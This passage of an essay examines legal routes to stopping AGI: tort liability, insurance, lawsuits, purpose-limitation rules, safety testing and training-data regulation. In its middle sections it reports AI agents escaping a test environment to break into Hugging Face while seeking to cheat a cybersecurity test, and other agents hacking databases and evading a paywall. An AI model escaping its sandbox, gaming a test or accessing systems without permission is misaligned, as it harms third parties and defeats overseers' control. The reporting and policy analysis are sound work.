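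Companies could also respond by preventing near misses without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. If a developer blocked its agents' network access after a break-in but did nothing about their tendency to attack other computers, there might be fewer small incidents while the risk of a large one stayed the same. Weil accepts that this could happen. In reply to a comment on his proposal, he wrote that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This condition is sensible, but a court would need to understand the cause of the failure well enough to apply it.

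Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for tort law, as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the central problem directly, since developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost.

Weil is right that a developer usually knows more than a regulator about how to make its own system safer. But a jury would have to set the damages, and it would find that at least as hard as a regulator would. If the true risk of the $10 trillion disaster were 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected harm would be $100 billion instead of $10 billion, and experts on AI often disagree by much more than a factor of ten. Punitive damages could still improve incentives where the estimates are only roughly right, but they would be an unreliable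 way to stop AGI because the amount would depend on a probability that nobody knows.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make companies pay for risk before an accident. In a February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance. The required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School. If the risk were 0.1%, an insurer covering the full $10 trillion would have to charge at least the expected harm, $10 billion. It would also have a strong reason to inspect the developer's safety measures before agreeing to provide cover.

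No insurer could pay such a claim. Anthropic warned in its IPO registration statement that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers are also adding broad AI exclusions to their ordinary policies. If insurers could together cover $500 billion, the fair premium for a 0.1% risk would be $500 million. That is five times the company's expected payment without insurance, but a twentieth of the expected harm. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that existing policies did not fully cover even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

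A strict insurance requirement could therefore work as a ban. If the law required a company to hold $10 trillion of cover before training an AGI, and no insurer sold that much, no company could lawfully train one. The requirement would then serve the same purpose as a compute cap, except that legislators would set an amount in dollars instead of FLOP.

However, governments have sometimes protected an industry that could not get enough insurance. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover an American nuclear accident only up to $60 million. Congress wanted nuclear power, so in 1957 it limited the industry's total liability to $560 million and had the government cover the difference. Legislators who want their country to lead in AI might well do the same.

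Neither insurance nor punitive damages can make anyone pay after human extinction, because no victims, courts or companies would remain. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to deter an executive who is already willing to risk dying with everyone else. A government could still try to charge for the risk in advance. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and at $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then cost $80 billion, which a very large company could pay, but a 0.1% risk would cost $80 trillion, far more than any company is worth.

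### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI, as a product. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

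The revision would not help in the break-in case because only individuals can claim under it. They can recover for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for data they use professionally. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless developer had caused a loss, but would not have made careful developers pay. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

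Members of the US Congress have proposed opposing changes to liability law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue under federal product liability law over AI systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers disclose how the systems work. A 2025 Rhode Island bill is closer to Weil's idea and would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI.

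California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is more modest. It stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm, so the developer in the break-in case would probably win.

Most cases against AI companies concern chatbot users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed after a teenager's suicide, and the parties later agreed to settle. One complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman combines strict product liability with negligence and other claims, according to Tech Observer. In September, The Guardian (2026) reported 30 new suits on behalf of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleging that ChatGPT induced the attacker to carry it out. These claims fit existing law better than a data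 breach victim's would, because they allege death or injury from a product on sale. Large awards might lead companies to make chatbots safer for vulnerable users, but the companies could do that and still develop AGI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A break-in much like the imagined one happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, an independent assessment found that the agents had been looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

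In the real case, unlike the imagined one, it is far from clear that OpenAI took ordinary care. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had loosened the models' safety restrictions for the test, and that some security researchers blamed a badly configured environment. Hugging Face might therefore be able to prove negligence. Product liability fits the case poorly because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Strict liability under the Restatement would again require physical harm, which a break-in to computer systems does not in itself involve.

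By late November 2026, no victim of the year's break-ins by AI agents had publicly claimed damages in court or reported receiving any. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company didn't have the time or resources for a legal fight. He asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million of computing power so that developers and researchers could build better defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. If a well-known technology company won't sue over such a well-documented attack, smaller victims seem even less likely to, and liability deters nobody if victims don't sue.

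A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead, filing its case against OpenAI in California on 29 September. The suit alleges that OpenAI disabled its agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended, and that its staff either knew about the unauthorised access or were wilfully blind to it, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* adds that the suit also accuses the company of knowing the agents were out of control. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

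LASST cannot win damages because it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain only court orders and the return of money they lost to the defendant. The agents did not attack LASST itself, so it has to show that it lost money in some other way. It says that it diverted resources to respond to the incident, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission or engaging in unfair practices that threaten the public. Such an order might make testing safer, but OpenAI could obey it and still build AGI.

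Other incidents also show that damages are a poor measure of danger. A later complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and got round a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. A court might award only the price of a subscription for the paywall incident, even though an agent that ignores one restriction may ignore more important ones.

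### Lawsuits to halt development

Four nonprofits filed that later complaint on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The practices they call unlawful include developing AGI and superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. Such an order would do far more than damages to stop the five companies from building AGI.

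The plaintiffs have a difficult case because no California statute prohibits AGI. They argue instead that the companies are violating the state's policy on safe AI development, creating a public nuisance and endangering computer systems. A judge would have to halt an entire line of research largely because of harm it might do later. Aguirre wants legislation that sets out when courts may do this, which would give a judge a stronger legal basis than a general unfair competition law.

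The argument for strict liability relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These warnings are reasonable evidence that the companies know about the danger. But if companies start losing lawsuits because of such statements, executives may stop making them, and regulators would lose a useful source of information.

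The order would be hard to apply, since the judge would need a way to decide whether one model is more capable than another. A model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing, or equally intelligent but able to work alone for longer. The order would also let the company with the best model keep its lead, and would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China.

State governments are seeking narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party (The Blaze, *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'*, 2026). Eight other states sued the company in October. They want financial penalties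 and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

No court had ruled on the nonprofits' request or Florida's by mid-November. By then, OpenAI had voluntarily paused training of its most capable models. A spokesman said it would resume once it had more safeguards, and that the rules should apply to the whole industry. The order Florida requested would let an outside reviewer decide when training could resume, but OpenAI could continue towards AGI once the reviewer approved the safeguards.

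## Rules that require a stated purpose

The nonprofits' lawsuit would require a judge to decide how capable a model is, whereas ethics critics want the law to start from a system's purpose. Several laws already impose consequences based on the purpose of a product or dataset.

Three different sets of rules and one proposal share this vocabulary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with personal data. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties that apply to a system depend on the purpose its provider states. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical products for named uses. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes extending purpose limitation to trained models.

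| Rule | What needs a purpose | When the rule applies | Would it forbid a general model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | Personal data | From collection onwards | No, though it restricts the personal data that can go into one |
| AI Act, intended purpose | An AI system | When the provider sells it or puts it into service | No |
| FDA approval | A medical product | Before sale | No, though the company could not sell it for unapproved medical uses |
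| Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier | A trained model and its training data | From before training | Possibly, depending on what counts as a purpose |

### Data, products and approved uses

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose, and bars them from later using the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. A shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa can't pass the address to a political party. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that phrases such as "future research" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague to count as specific. By that standard, "general assistance" would also be too vague.

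The GDPR's purpose limitation rule is weaker in practice than it sounds. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that a new use of data only has to be compatible with the old one, that the organisation judges this for itself, and that it can skip the assessment if people consent. Funta and Kohlenz write in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect sales records or loyalty-card data to train AI, but often want to use them for it later. The GDPR also doesn't cover anonymous data. It could make a general model more expensive or less well informed about people, but it doesn't prohibit generality as such.

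The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If that use is listed as high-risk, as screening job applicants is, heavy duties apply. Two companies could therefore face very different rules for the same model if they describe its purpose differently. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that a provider might claim a harmless purpose to avoid the duties. They would rather have a public authority decide, after considering everything the system could be used for.

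The FDA requires much more evidence. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The maker had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The FDA reported that the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. These figures are useful because the trial patients resembled the patients the product was meant for.

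FDA approval restricts the seller more than the customer. American doctors may use an approved device for conditions the approval doesn't cover, but the company may not promote those uses. The FDA regulates software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or a similar purpose. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant can therefore avoid this regulation even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it.

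Congress could reverse this by requiring approval for every AI product. The agency would then have nothing to approve if a company named no use, and no trial could show that a product was safe and effective for everything. This would be a strong rule against selling general AI. But a drug company needs permission to test a new molecule on people, not to make one in its laboratory, and an FDA for AI that followed the same pattern would let a company train AGI as long as it didn't sell it.

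### Purpose limitation for trained models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to apply earlier. In their main example, researchers at a university hospital train a model to detect depression and anxiety from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteer because they want to improve diagnosis. An insurance company then acquires the model and uses it on people who call its hotline.

The people most at risk were never patients at the hospital, and none of their data went into the model. If the model contains only anonymous data, the GDPR does not restrict its sale to the insurer. The GDPR applies when the insurer assesses a particular caller, but the caller may have to consent to the assessment to get insurance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that merely possessing such a model gives the insurer power over anyone whose voice it can record, and that the law should control this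 power before anyone uses it.

The proposal has two connected rules. A developer could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training on an existing dataset would also have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data had since been anonymized. The insurer could therefore neither use the hospital's model on its callers nor train its own on the hospital's recordings.

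Developers would have to consider the possible uses of a model before training it, including uses they did not intend. If any were high-risk, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register and get an authority's permission to publish the weights. The authority could instead require the developer to keep the model on its own servers, where the developer could control who used it and for what.

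At least one organisation already follows a similar principle voluntarily. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand collects recordings of the Māori language to revive it. In an interview the AI Now Institute published ahead of the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, Gebru recounts that an American company asked to license the data. Te Hiku refused because its work had to serve the Māori people first.

The proposal, read literally, would outlaw the way companies train general models today. Very few people put text on the web to train AI, and no developer could prove the original purpose of billions of pages. A developer could pay people to write new text for training, but matching the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model would take about 11.1 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. At five cents a word, that would cost about $555 billion.

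However, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not say they want to ban general models. They expect developers to register exceptionally large models, and they mention GPT-3 as a system whose supervision their rule might improve. In places they also require only that the purposes of the data and the model be compatible, which is easier to satisfy. In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), a German version of the argument, they write that developers must state specific purposes in advance and limit both the making and the use of a model to them. Whether this forbids general AI depends on how regulators interpret "specific". A regulator who accepted "answering users' questions" would allow ChatGPT, while one who applied the 2013 standard for personal data probably would not.

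### The argument from testing

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier worry about people using a model for the wrong thing. Gebru and Torres have a more basic objection to general systems, which is that nobody can test them properly. Their argument has four steps:

1. To show that a system is safe, engineers need a specification of what it will receive, what it should do and under what conditions.
2. A system meant for every task has no such specification.
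3. Nobody can therefore show that it is safe.
4. People should not build systems that they cannot show to be safe.

In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres write that "one cannot design appropriate tests" to decide what people should and should not use an all-purpose system for. Gebru makes the same point in the interview by saying that no engineer sets out to build a single vehicle that might carry one person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land or sea.

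She also compares older speech recognition with Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. The older systems misheard words, but she says they did not invent whole passages. Doctors have used Whisper to transcribe patient notes, and it has made things up. In one of her examples, Whisper turned a remark about somebody wearing a necklace into a sentence about a man with a "terror knife" who killed a number of people. She argues that in ordinary speech recognition, engineers know what goes in, what should come out and how the two should correspond. ChatGPT accepts any kind of input and can produce any kind of output, so she concludes that this approach is "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task".

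The Whisper example supports a narrower conclusion. Transcription is a well-defined task whichever model does it, so researchers could check Whisper's transcripts against the recordings. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts examined. A more general design had apparently introduced a new kind of error into an old task, but testing could still reveal it. ChatGPT is a better example for Gebru's argument, because most of its answers can't be checked against a recording.

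The first step has good support from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents happen in complex systems. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, including the people who use it and the procedures they follow. A facial recognition model can be perfectly accurate and still help a government persecute a minority. So nobody can call a model safe in isolation, and Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron.

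Dobbe also describes the "curse of flexibility", an idea from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A bridge's materials limit how complicated it can be, but programmers can keep adding functions to software until nobody understands what it should do, or even what it shouldn't. When something goes wrong, they often add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. He regards generative AI as the extreme case, because its developers don't understand how their models work internally.

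Yet system safety also gives a reason to doubt the last step, because a safe system can contain an unreliable part. Airlines use AI to forecast the weather, and a wrong forecast is usually tolerable because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. Similarly, a company might let a general model draft letters that a clerk must approve. The model would remain untestable in Gebru's sense, but the company could test the whole arrangement for that use. Dobbe himself suggests simpler models for many safety-critical settings, which is a much smaller demand than giving up general models.

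### Tests for specific dangers, and general tools

Evaluators can test a model for particular dangers without knowing what it is for. Whatever its purpose, it should not help somebody make nerve gas or break into a hospital's computers. Evaluators can specify what the system must never do, try to make it do those things, and report how often they succeed. This looks like a counterexample to the second step.

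Some arithmetic shows how much such a test can prove. Suppose evaluators make n requests and the model gives no dangerous answers. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The evaluators can be 95% confident that p is below the value for which

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, or approximately p = 3 / n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million similar requests a day would produce 30,000 dangerous answers.

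The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. The company knew from IDx-DR's stated purpose that it should test people with diabetes who visit primary care clinics. Nobody knows what a fair sample of everything people might ask a general model would look like. Attackers also won't behave like average users, since they can keep trying until they find a request that works. Dobbe quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, as saying that evaluators often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

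Gebru and Torres are largely right that nobody can prove a general system safe by testing it. But a regulator needs only one convincing failure to stop a dangerous model, and a test without a stated purpose may be enough to find one. Such tests also carry risks, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one.

Another difficulty with the argument is that if a lack of purpose makes a product unacceptable, laptops seem to be unacceptable as well as AGI. A laptop can do accounts, edit films or control a machine, and its manufacturer cannot list everything its owner might do with it.

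One answer is that a computer does have a specification, but at a lower level. A processor's manual defines exactly what each instruction should do, and the manufacturer can check that adding two numbers gives the right sum. The program later gives the computer a purpose, and most of the safety testing happens at that stage. A company that makes an infusion pump has to show that its software delivers the right dose, but it doesn't have to show that the chip would be safe in every possible machine.

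A language model also has a low-level specification, which is to predict the next token. But a good perplexity score is almost no guide to whether the model's advice will hurt someone. The model also comes with abilities that a computer would get from separate programs, which people could test one by one. This difference is real but smaller than Gebru suggests. Leveson was already warning in 1995 about software that nobody understood, and people continued to write such software.

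People, like general AI, can do many kinds of things, so an employer can't test a new accountant for everything she might do. The employer relies instead on her qualifications, on supervision and on the law. This works partly because one dishonest accountant can do only limited damage. But an AI company can run a million copies of the same model, all with the same flaws.

The last step of Gebru and Torres's argument is a judgement about how much proof of safety to demand. Most people accept products that nobody has proved safe when the worst outcome is fairly mild. Aguirre demands proof mainly for the systems his liability scheme covers, but anyone who accepts all four of Gebru and Torres's steps should oppose ChatGPT as well as AGI. That makes their argument simpler to apply than Aguirre's, because nobody has to decide when a system is dangerous enough to need proof, but it also makes legislatures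 much harder to persuade.

### How general models escaped the first AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, would have placed almost no duties on developers of general models with no predetermined use. Its main duties applied to high-risk systems, and whether a system was high-risk depended on its use. In effect, a company could reduce its duties by saying less about what its model was for.

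Under that draft, if OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to everyone, a small firm that turned it into a tool for ranking job applicants would have been responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, including those about data quality. But the firm could not have accessed the training data or changed how OpenAI had made the model.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on its own version in December 2022. It would have put some duties on the original developers and left the details to the Commission. But a developer could have avoided these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

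Researchers from DAIR, the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere objected to both versions in April 2023. Their paper, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), argued that some harms come from the model itself, whatever product it is used in. General models had produced hate speech and reproduced people's phone numbers and medical documents from the training data. Firms that built products on a model often could not correct these problems, but its developer could, and usually had far more money.

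They compared the proposed disclaimer to privacy notices, which companies publish and hardly anyone understands. A developer could pass responsibility to its customers by putting one sentence in its documentation. Instead, they wanted regulation at the development stage, with companies held accountable for their data and design choices and scrutinized before release. They also warned against relying on a few narrow benchmarks, because the tasks were too general for anyone to be sure that a model worked in every case.

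The brief's argument is close to Gebru and Torres's argument about testing, but the brief called for duties on general models rather than a ban. It also used a surprisingly broad definition of such models. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues endorsed the Council's wording, which listed speech recognition and translation among the functions of general-purpose AI. Three years later, however, Gebru cited speech recognition as a prime example of a well-defined task.

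The two positions are compatible if "purpose" can mean either a task or a use. Speech recognition has one task, turning sound into text, but people can use it to take a doctor's notes or to monitor a country's telephone calls. Engineers need a defined task to test whether a system works, and they also need a defined use to know whom it might harm. A law that requires only a stated task would permit the telephone monitoring system, while one that requires a stated use might restrict a simple transcription tool as well as AGI. Legislators who want to stop AGI would do better to limit a system's range of tasks, because a wide range is what makes it general.

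The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on the developers of large general models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, partly to protect their own AI companies. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The final law's rules for AI systems still depend mainly on intended purpose, but its duties for general-purpose models depend on generality, meaning the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

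Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If they trained the model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". They must then also evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 and Grok 4 are above this threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it.

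Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticised this threshold before the final text was public. They doubted that a single number could stand for a judgement about effects on society, and noted that most models then on the market probably fell below it. They also objected to exemptions for open-source models, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can use them for anything. The final law partly addresses the first criticism by letting the Commission change the threshold and name other models as systemic risks on grounds such as their abilities or number of users. It also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk.

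These rules don't forbid general models. Developers must document the tasks they intend a model to perform, but the law doesn't limit the number of tasks. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market if it poses a serious risk, but not merely because it has no particular purpose.

### If having no purpose were illegal

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act exempted models with no specific purpose from most of its rules. The final Act places extra duties on general models but still allows them. A purpose rule can stop general AI only if it makes building a model without a specific purpose illegal.

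No government has such a law, but one could be made by combining the strictest parts of the existing rules. Nobody could train or run an AI model until an authority had accepted a specific purpose for it, as the FDA does for a medical product before sale. The rule would apply from the start of training, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want. Four cases show what else it would need.

A company could train a general model as before, call it a coding assistant and get it approved for that purpose. Under the AI Act's test of intended purpose, the company's own description would largely determine how the model is classified, and writing code is not on the high-risk list. Under the FDA's method, the company would also have to prove that the model writes good code, but the model would still contain the same information about law, medicine and explosives.

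The authority would therefore have to test what the model can do outside its purpose. If a coding assistant passed a medical exam, the authority could refuse it. This resembles Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems. Deciding how much extra ability to allow would be difficult, since writing software for hospitals requires some knowledge of hospitals.

Coding is also an unusually broad purpose. A program can do almost anything a computer can, so an agent that writes and runs its own programs could trade shares, search for new drugs or attack a network and still be coding. The authority might have to accept only a much narrower purpose, such as completing lines a programmer has already begun. Many programmers would dislike this, but if "coding" counted as a specific purpose, the rule would permit much of what safety advocates mean by AGI.

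A developer might list 500 purposes, each specific enough on its own, such as translating menus or checking tax returns, that together describe a general model. The AI Act already raises a smaller version of this problem. MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives an example in which OpenAI bans the use of ChatGPT to screen job applicants, except by a few important clients. It is unclear whether all of ChatGPT would then be high-risk or only the part those clients use. One could treat that part as a separate system with its own purpose, but companies can't be sure without official guidance.

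Requiring evidence for every purpose would discourage companies from listing many purposes, but not necessarily enough. If each trial cost $2 million, testing a list of 500 uses would cost $1 billion, which the largest AI companies could pay. Testing each use separately would also miss dangers that arise when an agent combines tasks. An agent that can read email and make bank payments might send money in response to a fraudulent message, even if it had passed a separate test on each task. With 500 tasks there are 124,750 possible pairs, and a long project may combine many more than two tasks.

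To prevent this, the law could limit each model to one purpose or a few closely related ones. The limit would also have to apply to the base model. Otherwise a company could train one general model, make 500 versions of it and register each for a single use. Each version would look narrow to its customers, but the company would still have the general model on its servers.

In 2020 scientists tested AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, on proteins whose shapes other laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 is a very good example of the well-scoped systems that Gebru and Torres favor. It has a definite task and an independent way to check its answers, so even a strict purpose rule should allow it.

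The uses of an AI system that predicts protein shapes are much less definite than its task. Biologists can use a protein's shape to design a medicine, to study a disease or perhaps to make a toxin more effective. If the authority demanded a single use, it might have to forbid one of the most valuable AI systems in science. If it accepted "biological research", it would be approving a purpose almost as vague as the phrases that data protection authorities rejected in 2013. Limiting tasks instead of uses avoids this choice but leaves a gap, because a narrow system such as MegaSyn can search for poisons without becoming any more general. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would at least make it unlawful to use a model trained on medical data for that search.

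Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier explain that the AI Act applies to models only once a company puts them on the market, not during training. The Act's preamble adds that the duties for general-purpose models should not cover purely internal use, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Even Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, who wanted regulation at the development stage, described the checks as something a company would do before release, so a company that never released its model might avoid them.

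Purpose limitation for models would cover this case because it applies to training. But the company might be able to state an acceptable purpose, such as "helping our engineers to write and test AI software", which is fairly specific, sounds harmless and affects nobody outside the company. That purpose also describes a system that could help to design its own successor, the use that worries safety advocates most. The authority would have to judge the purpose by its likely consequences, which requires the kind of prediction about future danger that a purpose rule seemed to avoid.

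To enforce a purpose rule on a model that a company uses only internally, a regulator would have to know that the model existed. If a model is on sale, customers, reviewers or competitors might complain that it does more than its licence allows, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model. The regulator would need inspectors with access to the company's computers, or some way to notice a large training run, such as the chip registries and power measurements that would support a compute cap.

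## Training-data rules and audits

To judge whether a model fits its stated purpose, a regulator needs to know what the developer trained it on and what it can do. Several years before ChatGPT, ethics critics designed standard documents for recording this information, and they want the law to require these documents.

### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet explains why a dataset was assembled, what it contains, how it was collected, whether the people in it consented, which uses it suits and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), taking the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating conditions.

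A model card gives the trained model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and test results for different groups of people. If a program detects 90% of cancers in a test where half the cancer patients are women, its model card would show whether it detects, say, 98% of the men's cancers and only 82% of the women's.

In *Oversight of AI*, her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) said that Google rewarded staff for launching things, so she and her colleagues created model cards to turn part of ethical review into something they could launch. She said the industry had not developed careful study of training data on its own, and that documentation should be compulsory. Developers could show sensitive material to independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, which answers much of the objection about trade secrets.

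Mitchell's main reason is that much of what a model will do can be predicted from its training data. In 2015 she gave her image system photographs of an explosion at an oil terminal that had injured dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, because the language in its training data was mostly positive. By the same reasoning, a model trained on instructions for hacking will probably be able to give them. Mitchell concludes that the solutions to present harms and to existential risk are "largely the same".

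Safety advocates have some reason to agree, because leaving material on hacking and weapons out of the training data would probably make a model less dangerous. But Mitchell acknowledges a dispute about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their data. Reinforcement learning makes a model's abilities even harder to predict, because the model can discover methods by trial and error that nobody wrote down. A datasheet might have shown that OpenAI's models were trained on material about hacking, but it would not have enabled anyone to predict the attack on Hugging Face.

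### Disclosure

The mildest data rule requires developers to disclose what data they trained on. DAIR asked for this in 2023, and the EU's AI Act now requires a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. They must also say whether they used licensed, customer or synthetic data. The summary still doesn't show a novelist whether her book was used for training.

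Even a complete list would not stop a general model, because a developer who publishes an accurate summary has obeyed the rule, whatever the summary contains. Disclosure mainly helps people enforce other laws, since nobody can sue over data they don't know a company has. Disclosure matters for AGI only if another law makes it illegal to use the data.

### Consent and privacy

A law requiring consent could make training on the open web illegal, because developers have no practical way to ask everyone who wrote the text.

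Canadian privacy regulators came close to this conclusion in May 2026, after a three-year investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had scraped more than 99% of its pre-training data from public websites. The regulators for British Columbia and Alberta found that the company had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the scraped data.

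Even so, nobody ordered OpenAI to stop. OIPC Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) lists the complaint as unresolved in those two provinces and, on consent, in Quebec. The federal regulator called it "conditionally resolved" after OpenAI promised clearer notices, better access to personal data and quarterly progress reports. All four regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. OpenAI had retired both models by the time the regulators reported.

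The federal regulator concluded that OpenAI could rely on people's implied consent with the new safeguards in place. Scassa (2026), in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, writes that this "moves closer to fantasy". She thinks the regulator stretched an outdated law to get the effect of "legitimate interests", a ground in European law that lets an organisation use personal data without consent, subject to safeguards.

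Privacy law is a poor way to stop general AI because a developer may be able to remove personal data and keep nearly everything else. One of OpenAI's safeguards is a filter that now masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training. A model can still learn grammar, chemistry and programming from a page after the author's name is removed. The filter did not satisfy regulators in British Columbia or Alberta, but a better one might leave a stricter regulator with few objections.

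Italy briefly stopped ChatGPT. A fault on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante also questioned the legal basis for training. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order in return for changes to privacy notices, people's rights over their data and the stated legal basis, and the service returned on 28 April with the same models.

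In November 2024 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training without an adequate legal basis. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts this as the only fine that European regulators had imposed on generative AI under the GDPR. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Ireland's regulator had taken over responsibility for OpenAI in February 2024, so the Garante no longer had the authority to penalise the company (PPC Land, 2026). The judge did not decide whether the training was lawful, and that question now falls to Ireland. The European Commission has proposed to clarify that training can count as a legitimate interest, which would make consent unnecessary in many cases.

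### Copyright

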